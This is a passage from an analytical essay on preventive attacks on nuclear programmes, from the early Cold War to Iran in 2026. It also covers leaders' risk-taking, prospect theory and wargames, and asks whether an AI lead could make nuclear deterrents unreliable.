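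Kennedy worried a great deal about a Chinese bomb. Fuhrmann reports that Kennedy's officials discussed using tactical nuclear weapons on China's nuclear sites, or sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had an envoy sound out Khrushchev about acting together, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. In September 1964 Lyndon Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it unprovoked. State Department planners had argued that a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power much, and that China could rebuild within a few years. China couldn't have retaliated with nuclear weapons, but it could have attacked Taiwan or American forces in Asia.

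By the time of its 1969 border crisis with the Soviet Union, China probably had a few nuclear weapons. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union bombed China's nuclear sites. American officials made clear that they would be seriously concerned. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear a long war against a huge army, and perhaps a Chinese nuclear strike on a Soviet city. Nobody outside the Kremlin could be sure whether Soviet leaders were considering an attack or only wanted to frighten Mao into negotiating.

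Other leaders came close. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Fuhrmann says fear of international condemnation was one reason. In 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants, and Defense Secretary William Perry later said they had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. North Korea had at most one or two crude bombs, but it could have shelled Seoul with ordinary artillery. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead, which held for about eight years.

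### Iraq, Syria and Stuxnet

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that if Saddam had got his bombs, "another Holocaust would have happened". Time was also short, because the reactor would soon have contained nuclear fuel, and bombing it then could have spread radiation over Baghdad. Begin also feared that his opponent in that month's election would not order the raid. Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons and was already fighting Iran, didn't retaliate at the time.

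Israel's raid on the Osiraq reactor certainly delayed any Iraqi plan to make plutonium there. It is harder to judge whether the raid made an Iraqi bomb less likely, because Saddam then put far more money and people into enriching uranium in secret. The raid may have made him more determined, and by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq may have been within a few years of a bomb.

Israel's 2007 attack on Syria was a clearer success. Ehud Olmert, then Israel's prime minister, asked George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that North Korea was helping Syria to build. Bush thought the air force could destroy it easily, but refused because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or a public justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed it that September. Olmert stayed silent afterwards so that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could ignore the raid without embarrassment, and Assad did.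 Syria bulldozed the site and never visibly tried again.

American and Israeli agencies almost certainly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that broke about a thousand Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. George W. Bush wanted an alternative to accepting an Iranian bomb or going to war, and Barack Obama continued the operation partly to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran. Both could expect a mild response, since Iran would struggle to prove who was responsible. Iranian hackers later attacked American banks and the Saudi state oil company, possibly in revenge. Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from almost no time to about two years.

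### Iran since June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran could soon have a bomb. Iran had no nuclear weapons but had over 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the roughly 90 per cent that weapons normally require. Iranian missiles killed about thirty people in Israel. Iran also fired at an American air base in Qatar, but American officials cited in TASS's *Iran still has almost all of its enriched uranium, IAEA chief says* said this caused no casualties or significant damage. A ceasefire began on 24 June.

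Before these strikes, American intelligence thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months. Afterwards it estimated nine to twelve months, according to a Reuters report summarised in JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026). So the strikes added about six months.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. American envoys had held indirect talks with Iran in the days before, according to CBS News' *U.N. nuclear watchdog chief says "a lot has survived"* (2026). Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. But his Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told the Senate in March that Iran had made no effort since June 2025 to rebuild its ability to enrich uranium.

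NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio has given other reasons for the war. He said that Israel was about to strike anyway and that Iran would then have retaliated against Americans. He also said Iran was building up missiles and drones as a "shield" around its nuclear programme. The shield argument fits the theory of preventive war well, because a leader who expects an attack to become much more dangerous later has a reason to attack now, even if the rival is not yet building a bomb.

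Trump said in May that he had assumed the stock market would fall by 25 per cent, and that this was worth it. Iran attacked Israel, American bases and oil tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. *President Trump Just Set a New Goal for the Iran War* (Carlin, 2026) reports that at least 23 American service members were killed. Iran's much weaker response to the American strikes in 2025 may have made a second attack look safer than it was.

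After two months of war, American intelligence still thought Iran was nine to twelve months from a bomb. Israel National News' *US report* explains that this was partly because American forces had mostly attacked conventional military targets and arms factories. Rubio and other officials argue that destroying Iran's air defences reduced the nuclear threat, because Iran would find it harder to protect its nuclear sites (LB.ua's *Reuters*, 2026). Weaker air defences would make the next attack easier, but they don't increase the time Iran needs to build a bomb.

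The estimates are also easy to misread, because they measure how long Iran would need if it started building a bomb now. That is why the figure was the same in May 2026 as in the summer of 2025. American intelligence and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectors, believe that Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003. If they are right, Iran was not building a bomb when it was attacked, and the attacks may only have increased the time it would need if it decided to build one.

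In late October 2026, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said inspectors had seen no attempt to repair the damaged sites. But Iran was still keeping them out of most of its nuclear facilities, so they couldn't check what had happened to the enriched uranium. Iran could also be working elsewhere. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

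Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes solve a commitment problem and avoid an attack by giving up the source of its new strength. Trump's government is asking for roughly this in the talks, where it wants Iran to hand over its enriched uranium and stop enriching for years, perhaps decades. But Iran faces a commitment problem too, because the uranium is much of its bargaining power and the United States might attack again once it is gone. Trump left an earlier nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018.

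The two governments signed a framework agreement in June, but the talks stalled over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the two sides have fought on and off since July. American intelligence judged in July that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026). On 22 November, Trump said he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if there was no deal (JNS, *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached*, 2026).

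### Does nuclear retaliation deter attacks?

| Target | What leaders did | Could the target have retaliated with nuclear weapons? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Rejected an attack | No | None |
| Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Rejected an attack | Yes, at first mainly against American allies | None |
| China, 1963–64 | Rejected an attack | No | None |
| China, 1969 | Hinted at an attack | Yes, with a few weapons | None |
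| Iraq, 1981 | Bombed a reactor | No | Disputed |
| Syria, 2007 | Bombed a reactor | No | Apparently permanent |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Sabotaged centrifuges | No | Up to about two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Bombed nuclear sites | No | About six months |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Went to war | No | No change in American estimates by May |

In all of these cases, leaders attacked only targets that had no nuclear weapons. But they also didn't attack the Soviet Union before 1949 or China in 1964, when neither could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. Being safe from nuclear retaliation may be close to a requirement for attacking a rival's programme, but it isn't enough to make leaders attack.

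For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. States were more likely to do so if the two countries had a history of violent conflict, if the target was highly autocratic and if their foreign policy interests diverged. The prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation didn't seem to deter them. Researchers who later reran the analysis with the original data and code got the same estimate for the link with past violent conflict.

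This seems to conflict with what Fuhrmann says about cases such as the American decisions on China and North Korea, where fear of a costly war helped to prevent an attack. Both could be true, because the data include leaders who considered an attack but were afraid to go ahead, as well as those who attacked. The results may therefore reflect what makes leaders consider an attack more than what stops them at the last moment. The data also cover only targets without nuclear weapons, so they can't show whether the threat of nuclear retaliation deters attacks.

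The apparent rule has a few exceptions. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme, although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed by a long way. Saddam was already at war with an American-led coalition, and he put no chemical warheads on the missiles he fired at Israel, perhaps because he feared a nuclear reply. In June 2025 Ukraine used smuggled drones to destroy Russian long-range bombers, some of which could carry nuclear weapons, but it was trying to protect its cities from those bombers rather than stop Russia from developing something new. Both attackers were already at war with a much stronger enemy, so they had less to lose.

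Covert sabotage is a more troubling exception, because a government can order it in peacetime. Obama reportedly stepped up cyberattacks on North Korea's missile programme in 2014, eight years after the country's first nuclear test. If the reports are right, he was willing to interfere secretly with a nuclear-armed country's weapons, though he didn't bomb them.

Open attacks stop once a rival has a working nuclear arsenal, but it is hard to tell how much of this restraint comes from fear of retaliation. Leaders may hold back because an attack has become more dangerous, or because it would prevent less now that the main shift in power has already happened.

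The most useful cases for separating the two are those in which a nuclear-armed rival was about to become much stronger. The Soviet Union was in that position in the early 1950s, when it had atomic bombs and was developing the hydrogen bomb. So was China in 1969, when it had a few weapons and was building more. A nuclear power on the verge of superintelligence would be in the same position. Neither Eisenhower nor Brezhnev attacked, which suggests that even a modest arsenal can deter a preventive attack. But both had a fallback, because they could expect to keep a strong deterrent after the rival caught up.

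## Do some leaders tolerate more risk than others?

Leaders seem to differ in how much risk they will take, and researchers have linked some of these differences to leaders' backgrounds and to how they hold power. The links are too weak to predict what any one leader would do in a nuclear crisis. Circumstances may matter as much as character, because people who are cautious when things are going well often take risks when they think they are losing.

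### Gambling to avoid a loss

Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, describe a choice between losing $900 for certain and taking a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $900 either way, but a large majority of people take the gamble. When the choice is between a certain gain of $850 and a 90 per cent chance of gaining $1,000, most people take the certain gain, even though the gamble is worth more on average.

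Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained choices like these with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, usually what they already have or expect, and losses hurt more than equal gains please. In estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, a gain of *x* feels as good as *x*<sup>0.88</sup>, while a loss of *x* feels as bad as

$$2.25\,x^{0.88}$$

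People also treat a very likely loss as less likely than it is, weighing a 90 per cent chance as if it were about 77 per cent. With these estimates, the certain loss of $900 scores −895 and the gamble −761. If people weighed the 90 per cent correctly, the gamble would score −884, barely better than the certain loss. Most of its appeal therefore comes from the extra weight people give to the chance of escaping the loss.

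A leader who thinks his country is declining faces a similar choice. Suppose the country's position is worth 100 today and will fall to 70 if he does nothing. He could start a confrontation that has a 25 per cent chance of keeping it at 100 and a 75 per cent chance of leaving it at 55. On average, the confrontation leaves the country at about 66, which is worse than doing nothing. But if he still thinks of 100 as normal, doing nothing scores −45 and the confrontation about −40, so he chooses the confrontation.

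Now suppose he has got used to the idea of 70. The same confrontation is then a small chance of gaining 30 and a large chance of losing 15. It scores about −9, which is worse than doing nothing, so he stays at peace. The two leaders face identical prospects and differ only in what they regard as theirs. (In the theory of preventive war, by contrast, a declining state attacks because attacking really is its better bet.)

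Both sides in a dispute can feel that they are losing. In an example from Kahneman and Renshon, a country that captures territory soon regards the land as its own, while the country that lost it still sees it as stolen, so both will take risks to avoid a loss. Something similar could happen with AI if an American president saw the lead as rightfully America's and a Chinese leader saw American chip controls as robbing China of a position it was about to reach.

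Prospect theory can also predict caution, because people exaggerate small probabilities. In the 1992 estimates, a 1 per cent chance of a loss counts as about 4 per cent. Suppose a leader would lose 30 by conceding and 2,000 in a nuclear war, and the rival will give way unless war comes first. At a 1 per cent risk of war, the average loss from standing firm is 20, so a leader who minimised his average loss would stand firm. Under prospect theory, standing firm scores about −72 and conceding −45, so he would concede. The same leader might therefore be unusually careful about a small risk of nuclear war, but gamble once he thought disaster was likely whatever he did.

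### Hawkish biases

Kahneman and Renshon list seven well-established biases and argue that nearly all of them favour hawks. They claim that a leader who listens to a hawkish adviser and a dovish one will tend to give the hawk's arguments more weight than they deserve.

Overconfidence is the most obvious danger. If each side in a dispute thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, at least one of them is badly wrong, and both may prefer fighting to compromising. Dominic Johnson, Rose McDermott and colleagues tested this in 2006 with a wargame. They recruited people around Cambridge, Massachusetts, to run fictional countries for six rounds, in which they could negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing. Before the game, most players overestimated how well they would do, and those who launched unprovoked attacks were especially overconfident. The link between overconfidence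 and attack was statistically significant only among men.

People also attribute others' behaviour too much to character and too little to circumstances. In a 1967 experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers thought of him. Even when participants knew that the writer had not chosen which side to take, they tended to assume the writer believed it. A leader with this bias will take a rival's military build-up as proof of hostility. He may also dismiss a concession as forced, and so continue to see the rival as hostile even when it behaves well.

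People also overestimate how well others can read their intentions, as Dean Acheson did over the NATO treaty. He made the same mistake in the Korean War, when American-led forces advanced towards the Chinese border after China had threatened to intervene. Acheson later wrote that the Chinese could have had no evidence that these forces meant to threaten them. China intervened and drove the forces back well south of Seoul.

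Another bias makes people plan for a war as if it were certain to happen. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a game with a 75 per cent chance of ending at once with nothing. Those who got past that stage could have either $30 for certain or an 80 per cent chance of $45, but they had to choose before the game began. About 74 per cent chose the $30. When the researchers combined the two stages and described the same options as a 25 per cent chance of $30 or a 20 per cent chance of $45, 58 per cent preferred the $45.

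Kahneman and Renshon see the same mistake in the Israeli debate over returning the Sinai peninsula to Egypt in the late 1970s. Hawks were right that Sinai would help Israel in a war, but they neglected how much returning it could lower the chance of one. In an AI race, officials could make this mistake by focusing on how a war with a superintelligent rival would go and overlooking whether their own preparations made it more likely.

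Adversaries also undervalue each other's proposals. Israeli Jews rated an actual Israeli peace plan less favourably when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it. Because people feel their own losses more than the other side's, an agreement to cut both arsenals by 10 per cent can seem unfair to both countries.

### Do laboratory findings apply to leaders?

Kahneman and Renshon think it would be unreasonable to expect a theory of choices between gambles for known sums of money to predict whether a leader will go to war. They call their seven biases hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed at the time, and they admit they found no deep reason why so many of them favour hawks.

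The reference point is the hardest part of prospect theory to check. A historian who knows that a leader gambled can nearly always find something the leader was afraid of losing. Khrushchev may have sent missiles to Cuba because he felt he was losing the arms race, or because he saw a cheap way to catch up. Without evidence of the leader's reference point from before the decision, prospect theory can explain either a gamble or caution afterwards, but it can't predict which the leader will choose.

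Experience may also reduce some biases. People who often trade sports memorabilia, for example, are less reluctant than others to part with things they own. But in one study, professional financial analysts were just as overconfident as students, even about their own fields. Culture may also matter, since Japanese participants in another study showed much less unrealistic optimism than Canadians.

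Politicians seem to make common decision-making errors too. Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were at least as prone to these errors as ordinary citizens, and more prone to persist with a failing project because they had already invested in it. Joshua Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared experiments on elites with matching experiments on the public and found that the two groups usually responded similarly. This makes it harder to dismiss laboratory findings just because most participants were students. But none of these politicians was deciding whether to risk a nuclear war, and people may think much harder when they are.

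The crises since 1945 are mixed evidence for hawkish biases. Leaders often misread their rivals and expected milder responses than they got, as the biases predict. But Kennedy and several others became more cautious as a crisis went on, whereas a leader who gambles to avoid losses might have become bolder. They may have seen nuclear war, rather than making a concession, as the loss they had to avoid.

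### Soldiers and rebels

Some researchers collect data on people who have actually led countries instead of extrapolating from students. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis argue in *Why Leaders Fight* that leaders' experiences before taking office affect how they behave in office. In *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (2014), Horowitz and Stam tested part of this argument on more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. They found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start wars and militarised disputes, which also include threats and shows of force.

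Horowitz and Stam argue that military service makes people comfortable with force, while combat teaches them the harm it does. In the 2012 draft of their article, leaders who had served without seeing combat started a dispute in 24 per cent of yearly observations, compared with 22 per cent for combat veterans and 14 per cent for leaders who had never served. After adjusting for factors such as national power, Horowitz and Stam no longer found that combat veterans were more likely to start disputes than leaders without military service. The published article gives smaller effects than the draft for leaders who had served without combat and for former rebels.

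In highly autocratic countries and those under military rule, leaders who had seen combat were more likely to start disputes, so combat doesn't seem to make every leader more careful. Horowitz and Stam suggest that such regimes may promote people whom violence has made more aggressive, while civilian institutions tend to screen them out.

Leaders are hard to compare because countries don't get them at random. A country with dangerous neighbours may be more likely to choose a former soldier, and more likely to end up in a dispute whoever leads it. For a fairer test, Horowitz and Stam looked at about a hundred leaders who took over because their predecessor had died of natural causes. Voters and party leaders presumably pay less attention to a deputy's background than to a leader's.

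In this smaller group, leaders who had served without seeing combat were still more likely to start disputes. Combat veterans seemed to be more likely to as well, though that result was weaker. So the test gives more support to the idea that military service matters than to the idea that combat makes leaders cautious. Former rebels didn't stand out, but the sample included hardly any.

Age may matter too. *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) used data on more than 100,000 pairs of states from 1875 to 2002. It found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, but that the pattern reversed in dictatorships that depended on one man.

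*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2013) examines the decision to pursue nuclear weapons, which is more like the decision to race. A government that tries to build nuclear weapons risks sanctions or a preventive attack to get a weapon that could make it much safer. The study covered 1,322 leaders between 1945 and 2000. After adjusting for other differences, it found that leaders who had taken part in an attempt to overthrow a government were 542 per cent more likely than other leaders to pursue nuclear weapons.

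That relative difference is huge, but most leaders never pursue nuclear weapons. Leaders were pursuing them in only about 3 per cent of the yearly observations. In the 1980s, the figure was 8.4 per cent for former rebels and 2.2 per cent for others.

Fuhrmann and Horowitz think former rebels value independence, distrust allies' promises to protect them and are more willing to take risks. The first two traits describe Mao Zedong and Charles de Gaulle well. Both had fought for control of their countries and thought a country without its own bomb would have to obey others. Either might therefore have wanted a bomb without being unusually willing to take risks.

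The category of former rebels is also very broad. It includes de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation in a regular uniform, and even non-violent campaigners such as Jawaharlal Nehru. The evidence comes from only 16 countries that pursued the bomb, and several of them are counted under successive leaders who inherited the programme. Seven of the former rebels led Yugoslavia, six of them in the 1980s, when its leaders took turns at the presidency. Fuhrmann and Horowitz got similar results when they compared leaders within the same country and when they adjusted for civil wars and coups, so instability alone probably doesn't explain the pattern. In a later summary, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2015) describe rebel experience as one factor among several.

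### Dictators and leaders who fear for their lives

A leader's background may matter less than whether anyone can punish him for a failed gamble. *Strongmen and Straw Men* (Weeks, 2012) compares dictatorships where party officials or generals can remove a leader who blunders into a war with personalist regimes, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In personalist regimes, the dictator controls promotions and the security services, so nobody can safely remove him.

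Weeks finds that dictatorships in which civilian elites can hold the leader to account start no more military conflicts than democracies. Personalist dictators start more, and so do military juntas, whose officers are more inclined than civilians to see force as a solution. Earlier research described in *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (2004) similarly found personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict and single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful.

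Again, it is hard to separate the leader from the system. A leader who took power by force may be unusually willing to use violence, and might have started wars even if he had faced a strong party committee. Juntas may also fight more partly because soldiers tend to take power in countries that already face threats to their territory.

Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans studied how the fear of losing office affects a leader's decisions. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), they found that leaders who were more likely to lose office were less likely to start an international crisis, contrary to the common theory that unpopular leaders start wars to distract the public. Their book *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) explains this by distinguishing between the ways leaders lose office. Leaders have little to gain from a war if they expect to lose an election, but may have a lot to gain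 if they expect a coup, because those who lose power by force often end up in exile, in prison or dead.

Such a leader may gamble even when the gamble is bad for his country. If conceding would probably get him killed, a war with a one-in-five chance of saving him may look attractive, since losing would leave him no worse off. Kahneman and Renshon make a similar point about leaders who refuse to surrender in a lost war. Nuclear weapons weaken this incentive somewhat, because a leader who starts a nuclear war to escape a coup may die in the war. But he might think a limited nuclear strike, or only the threat of one, would stop the fighting before it killed him.

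A president who leaves office peacefully usually keeps his life and freedom, so this kind of gamble should tempt democratic leaders less. They can still take risks for political gain or to protect their reputations.

### Would ordinary people and politicians use nuclear weapons?

Researchers can't observe leaders other than Truman deciding whether to use nuclear weapons, so some ask other people to imagine the decision. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a fictional news story about a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear weapons. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options had the same chance of success, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed.

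In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described a hypothetical war with Iran to a sample of Americans. The United States could invade, which would kill 20,000 Americans, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to make Iran surrender, which would kill 100,000 civilians. A little over half of the respondents preferred the bomb. Almost half still preferred it when it would kill two million civilians.

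These results count against the idea that the public has an absolute taboo against using nuclear weapons. A president who wanted to use one against a country that had none might expect a lot of public support, at least at first. But neither Syria nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and the researchers told people in advance roughly what each option would achieve. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about whether people would risk a nuclear attack on their own cities.

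Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco surveyed members of the German parliament and German citizens for *Elite–Public Gaps in Attitudes to Nuclear Weapons* (2022). They found gaps between the two groups, which is a reason not to treat polls of the public as a substitute for politicians' views. But Germany has no nuclear weapons of its own, so its legislators have never had to think about ordering a nuclear strike.

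### What people do in wargames

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Reid Pauly, 2018) studies the records of 26 wargames that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972. The games are useful because the players were the kind of people who advise presidents, and some had done so in real crises. Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents who had none. They worried that nobody could predict how the conflict would escalate, and that using the bomb would ruin America's reputation. Thomas Schelling helped run games about Berlin in 1961, and the organisers were struck by how hard it was to get the players to start a war at all.

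A later American game had a less reassuring result. In *The Bomb* (2020), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes an exercise from Barack Obama's last years as president, in which Russia fired a nuclear weapon at NATO troops while invading a Baltic country. The deputy heads of departments decided to respond with conventional forces and rally the world against Russia. Their bosses, playing the same scenario, decided to fire nuclear weapons at Belarus, which had nothing to do with the attack. Both groups served the same president and had similar intelligence. One pair of games can't show that senior officials are generally more aggressive, but it is an example of how much a decision can depend on who makes it.

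Andrew Reddie and Bethany Goldblum wanted games they could run many times and analyse statistically, so they helped to design an online game in which players run rival countries and the experimenters vary which nuclear weapons each country has. *Evidence of the Unthinkable* (2023) combines data from the game with a survey experiment. Some players used nuclear weapons. Because everyone plays by the same rules, this approach is better than a traditional wargame for testing whether a particular weapon changes behaviour, but most players have little in common with presidents, so it is worse for finding out what a president would do.

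In December 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, published *Confronting Armageddon*, which reports on 15 war games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028. Some games ended without nuclear use and others in nuclear war. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the China team thought its invasion was failing and that defeat might bring down the Communist Party. Offers that let the Chinese side save face did more to prevent nuclear use than American nuclear threats.

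These results fit both prospect theory and Chiozza and Goemans' work on leaders who fear forcible removal. However, the people playing China were guessing how Chinese leaders would think. If they had learned from books that cornered dictators gamble, they may have gambled because they thought their characters would. Pauly's officials had the advantage of playing roles close to their own jobs.

Nobody dies in a wargame, and it is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Players may be more reckless because they will all go home afterwards, or more restrained because losing a fictional Taiwan won't cost them their careers. They are also less tired and frightened than leaders in a long crisis. Games are more useful for finding situations in which people feel pushed to escalate than for estimating how often a real leader would do it. (Researchers have also had language models play national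 leaders, but the results are evidence about the models.)

### What advisers and launch procedures change

An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement. The Secretary of Defense has no veto, though an officer could refuse an order he or she thought was illegal. A president who wanted to launch missiles before incoming ones destroyed them might have less than ten minutes to decide. A president's tolerance for risk therefore matters most in a sudden crisis, when advisers have little time to correct a mistake.

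Other countries' procedures may slow their leaders down more. China traditionally stored most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so many people would have had to act before it could launch. This would have given them time to object or discover a false alarm. American officials think China is now moving part of its force towards faster launch. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the general staff are each believed to have a nuclear briefcase, but it is unclear whether the president needs the other two's consent.

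Launch procedures restrain only the last step, however. A leader can blockade an island, sabotage a data centre or move bombers forward without following those procedures, and most crises become dangerous through steps like these. Advisers matter more in these earlier decisions because leaders usually have time to discuss them.

Advisers don't reliably make a leader more cautious. Most of Kennedy's wanted to bomb Cuba, and his decisions were safer because he questioned them. Kahneman and Renshon cite research suggesting that groups can be even more likely than individuals to persist with a failing policy, especially when the person who chose it is still in charge. In *No Substitute for Experience* (2017), Elizabeth Saunders compares the two Presidents Bush, who had several of the same advisers for their wars with Iraq. She argues that the elder Bush's foreign policy experience helped him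 supervise them, while his son was less able to spot weak planning.

A leader also chooses most of his advisers. If he replaces the people who disagree with him, his meetings may no longer give him any useful criticism. Independent advisers are most valuable when they won't lose their jobs for telling him that a plan will fail.

### What Trump's and Xi's records support

The statistics on leaders' backgrounds don't fit Trump and Xi well. Trump never served in the military, so by that measure he should be less likely to use force. Xi served in uniform as a secretary to a senior defence official from 1979 to 1982 but never saw combat, which would probably put him in the group more likely to use force. Yet Trump has gone to war with Iran, while China hasn't fought a war under Xi. Two cases can't refute a study of more than 2,500 leaders, but they show how little such a study helps predict what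 one person will do.

Trump's record supports the claim that he will use force against countries that can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that he sometimes changes his mind. In June 2019 he approved strikes on Iran and then called them off shortly before they were due, saying the likely deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an American drone. Seven months later he ordered the killing of an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani. He threatened North Korea, which had nuclear weapons, but didn't attack it.

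Xi has taken smaller military risks, some of them against a nuclear power. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones on their disputed border, and at least 24 of them died, but neither side opened fire. It is uncertain how much Xi personally decided in that clash. In August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, China fired missiles into the sea around the island. Both episodes are consistent with a leader who applies pressure while trying to avoid war.

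China used to be a good example of a dictatorship in which other party leaders could restrain the top leader. Xi has weakened that restraint by removing the presidential term limit in 2018 and dismissing senior generals, including a vice-chairman of the body that commands the armed forces. If Weeks is right, this makes China somewhat more likely to start a military conflict than it was under his predecessors. But China still has a powerful party organisation, so it may not behave like the regimes of Saddam Hussein or Muammar Gaddafi.

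Neither man has had to choose between accepting a serious, permanent loss to another nuclear power and gambling to avoid it, so their records are weak evidence about which they would choose.

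## Could AI make a nuclear deterrent unreliable?

AI could weaken a nuclear deterrent, but to make it useless, an attacker would need near-perfect results against several kinds of weapon at almost the same moment, without being able to rehearse the whole attack. A leader might still fear that a rival could succeed, and that fear could be dangerous even if it were wrong.

### What a leader would lose if the deterrent survived

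Accepting a large risk of nuclear war to avoid conceding an AI race makes sense only if conceding would be comparably bad. That is hard to believe if a leader could still certainly retaliate against a rival with superintelligence, because the leader's country could then lose the race without being subjugated.

In that case, according to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), a rival with AGI could win proxy wars and expand in places like the South China Sea, where an American nuclear threat wouldn't be believable. But the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory.

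Fearon reaches a similar conclusion in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his 2025 essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Like Powell, he compares a nuclear crisis to an auction. AGI might make a country much richer and its army much better, but neither would let it safely invade a nuclear power. He expects AGI to matter more in wars against countries without nuclear weapons, or over territory that isn't vital. Even there, he guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves to cross ground. The dangers from AGI that worry him most are propaganda that destroys trust and terrorists with home-made pathogens.

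Even a deterrent that survives doesn't protect against everything. *Against racing to AGI* warns that autonomous weapons could cause havoc without obviously crossing a nuclear red line. For example, a rival might disable one power station after another, with no single attack worth a nuclear war. Fearon would answer that the victim can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. That argument is convincing if the rival is trying to overthrow the victim's government, but less so if the victim is slowly losing trade and influence.

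### How complete a first strike would have to be

Suppose a country has 300 warheads and an attacker destroys 99 per cent of them. The three that are left could destroy the centres of three cities. The table shows how the result changes with the chance of destroying each warhead, assuming the attacker's failures are independent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left out of 300 | Chance that none is left |
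|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A 5 per cent chance of a clean strike is worth taking only if the prize is worth at least 19 times the damage from failure, according to the first-strike formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. At a 74 per cent chance, the prize need only be worth about a third of that damage. So the attacker would need to know whether its weapons were 99 or 99.9 per cent effective. To be 95 per cent confident that they failed less than once in a thousand times, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure.

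A large part of Fearon's argument is that a disarming strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps, which nobody could test together against a real enemy. He doesn't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success.

Warheads also tend to survive in batches, since an attacker who misses one submarine misses everything on board. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six things an attacker would have to do:

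- stop the victim from launching on warning, before the first warheads land
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
- destroy the missile silos
- intercept whatever survives
- overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale nevertheless thinks a large AI lead could make all this possible by the mid-2030s. More accurate missiles might weaken the taboo, because they could carry much smaller warheads and kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions.

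### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could produce a "transparent ocean" in which submarines can no longer hide. In Pimpale's version, radar satellites would look for the wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Neither method could follow a submarine continuously, so underwater drones would have to trail each one until the attack. The attacker would have to find and trail every missile submarine at sea to prevent any of them from retaliating.

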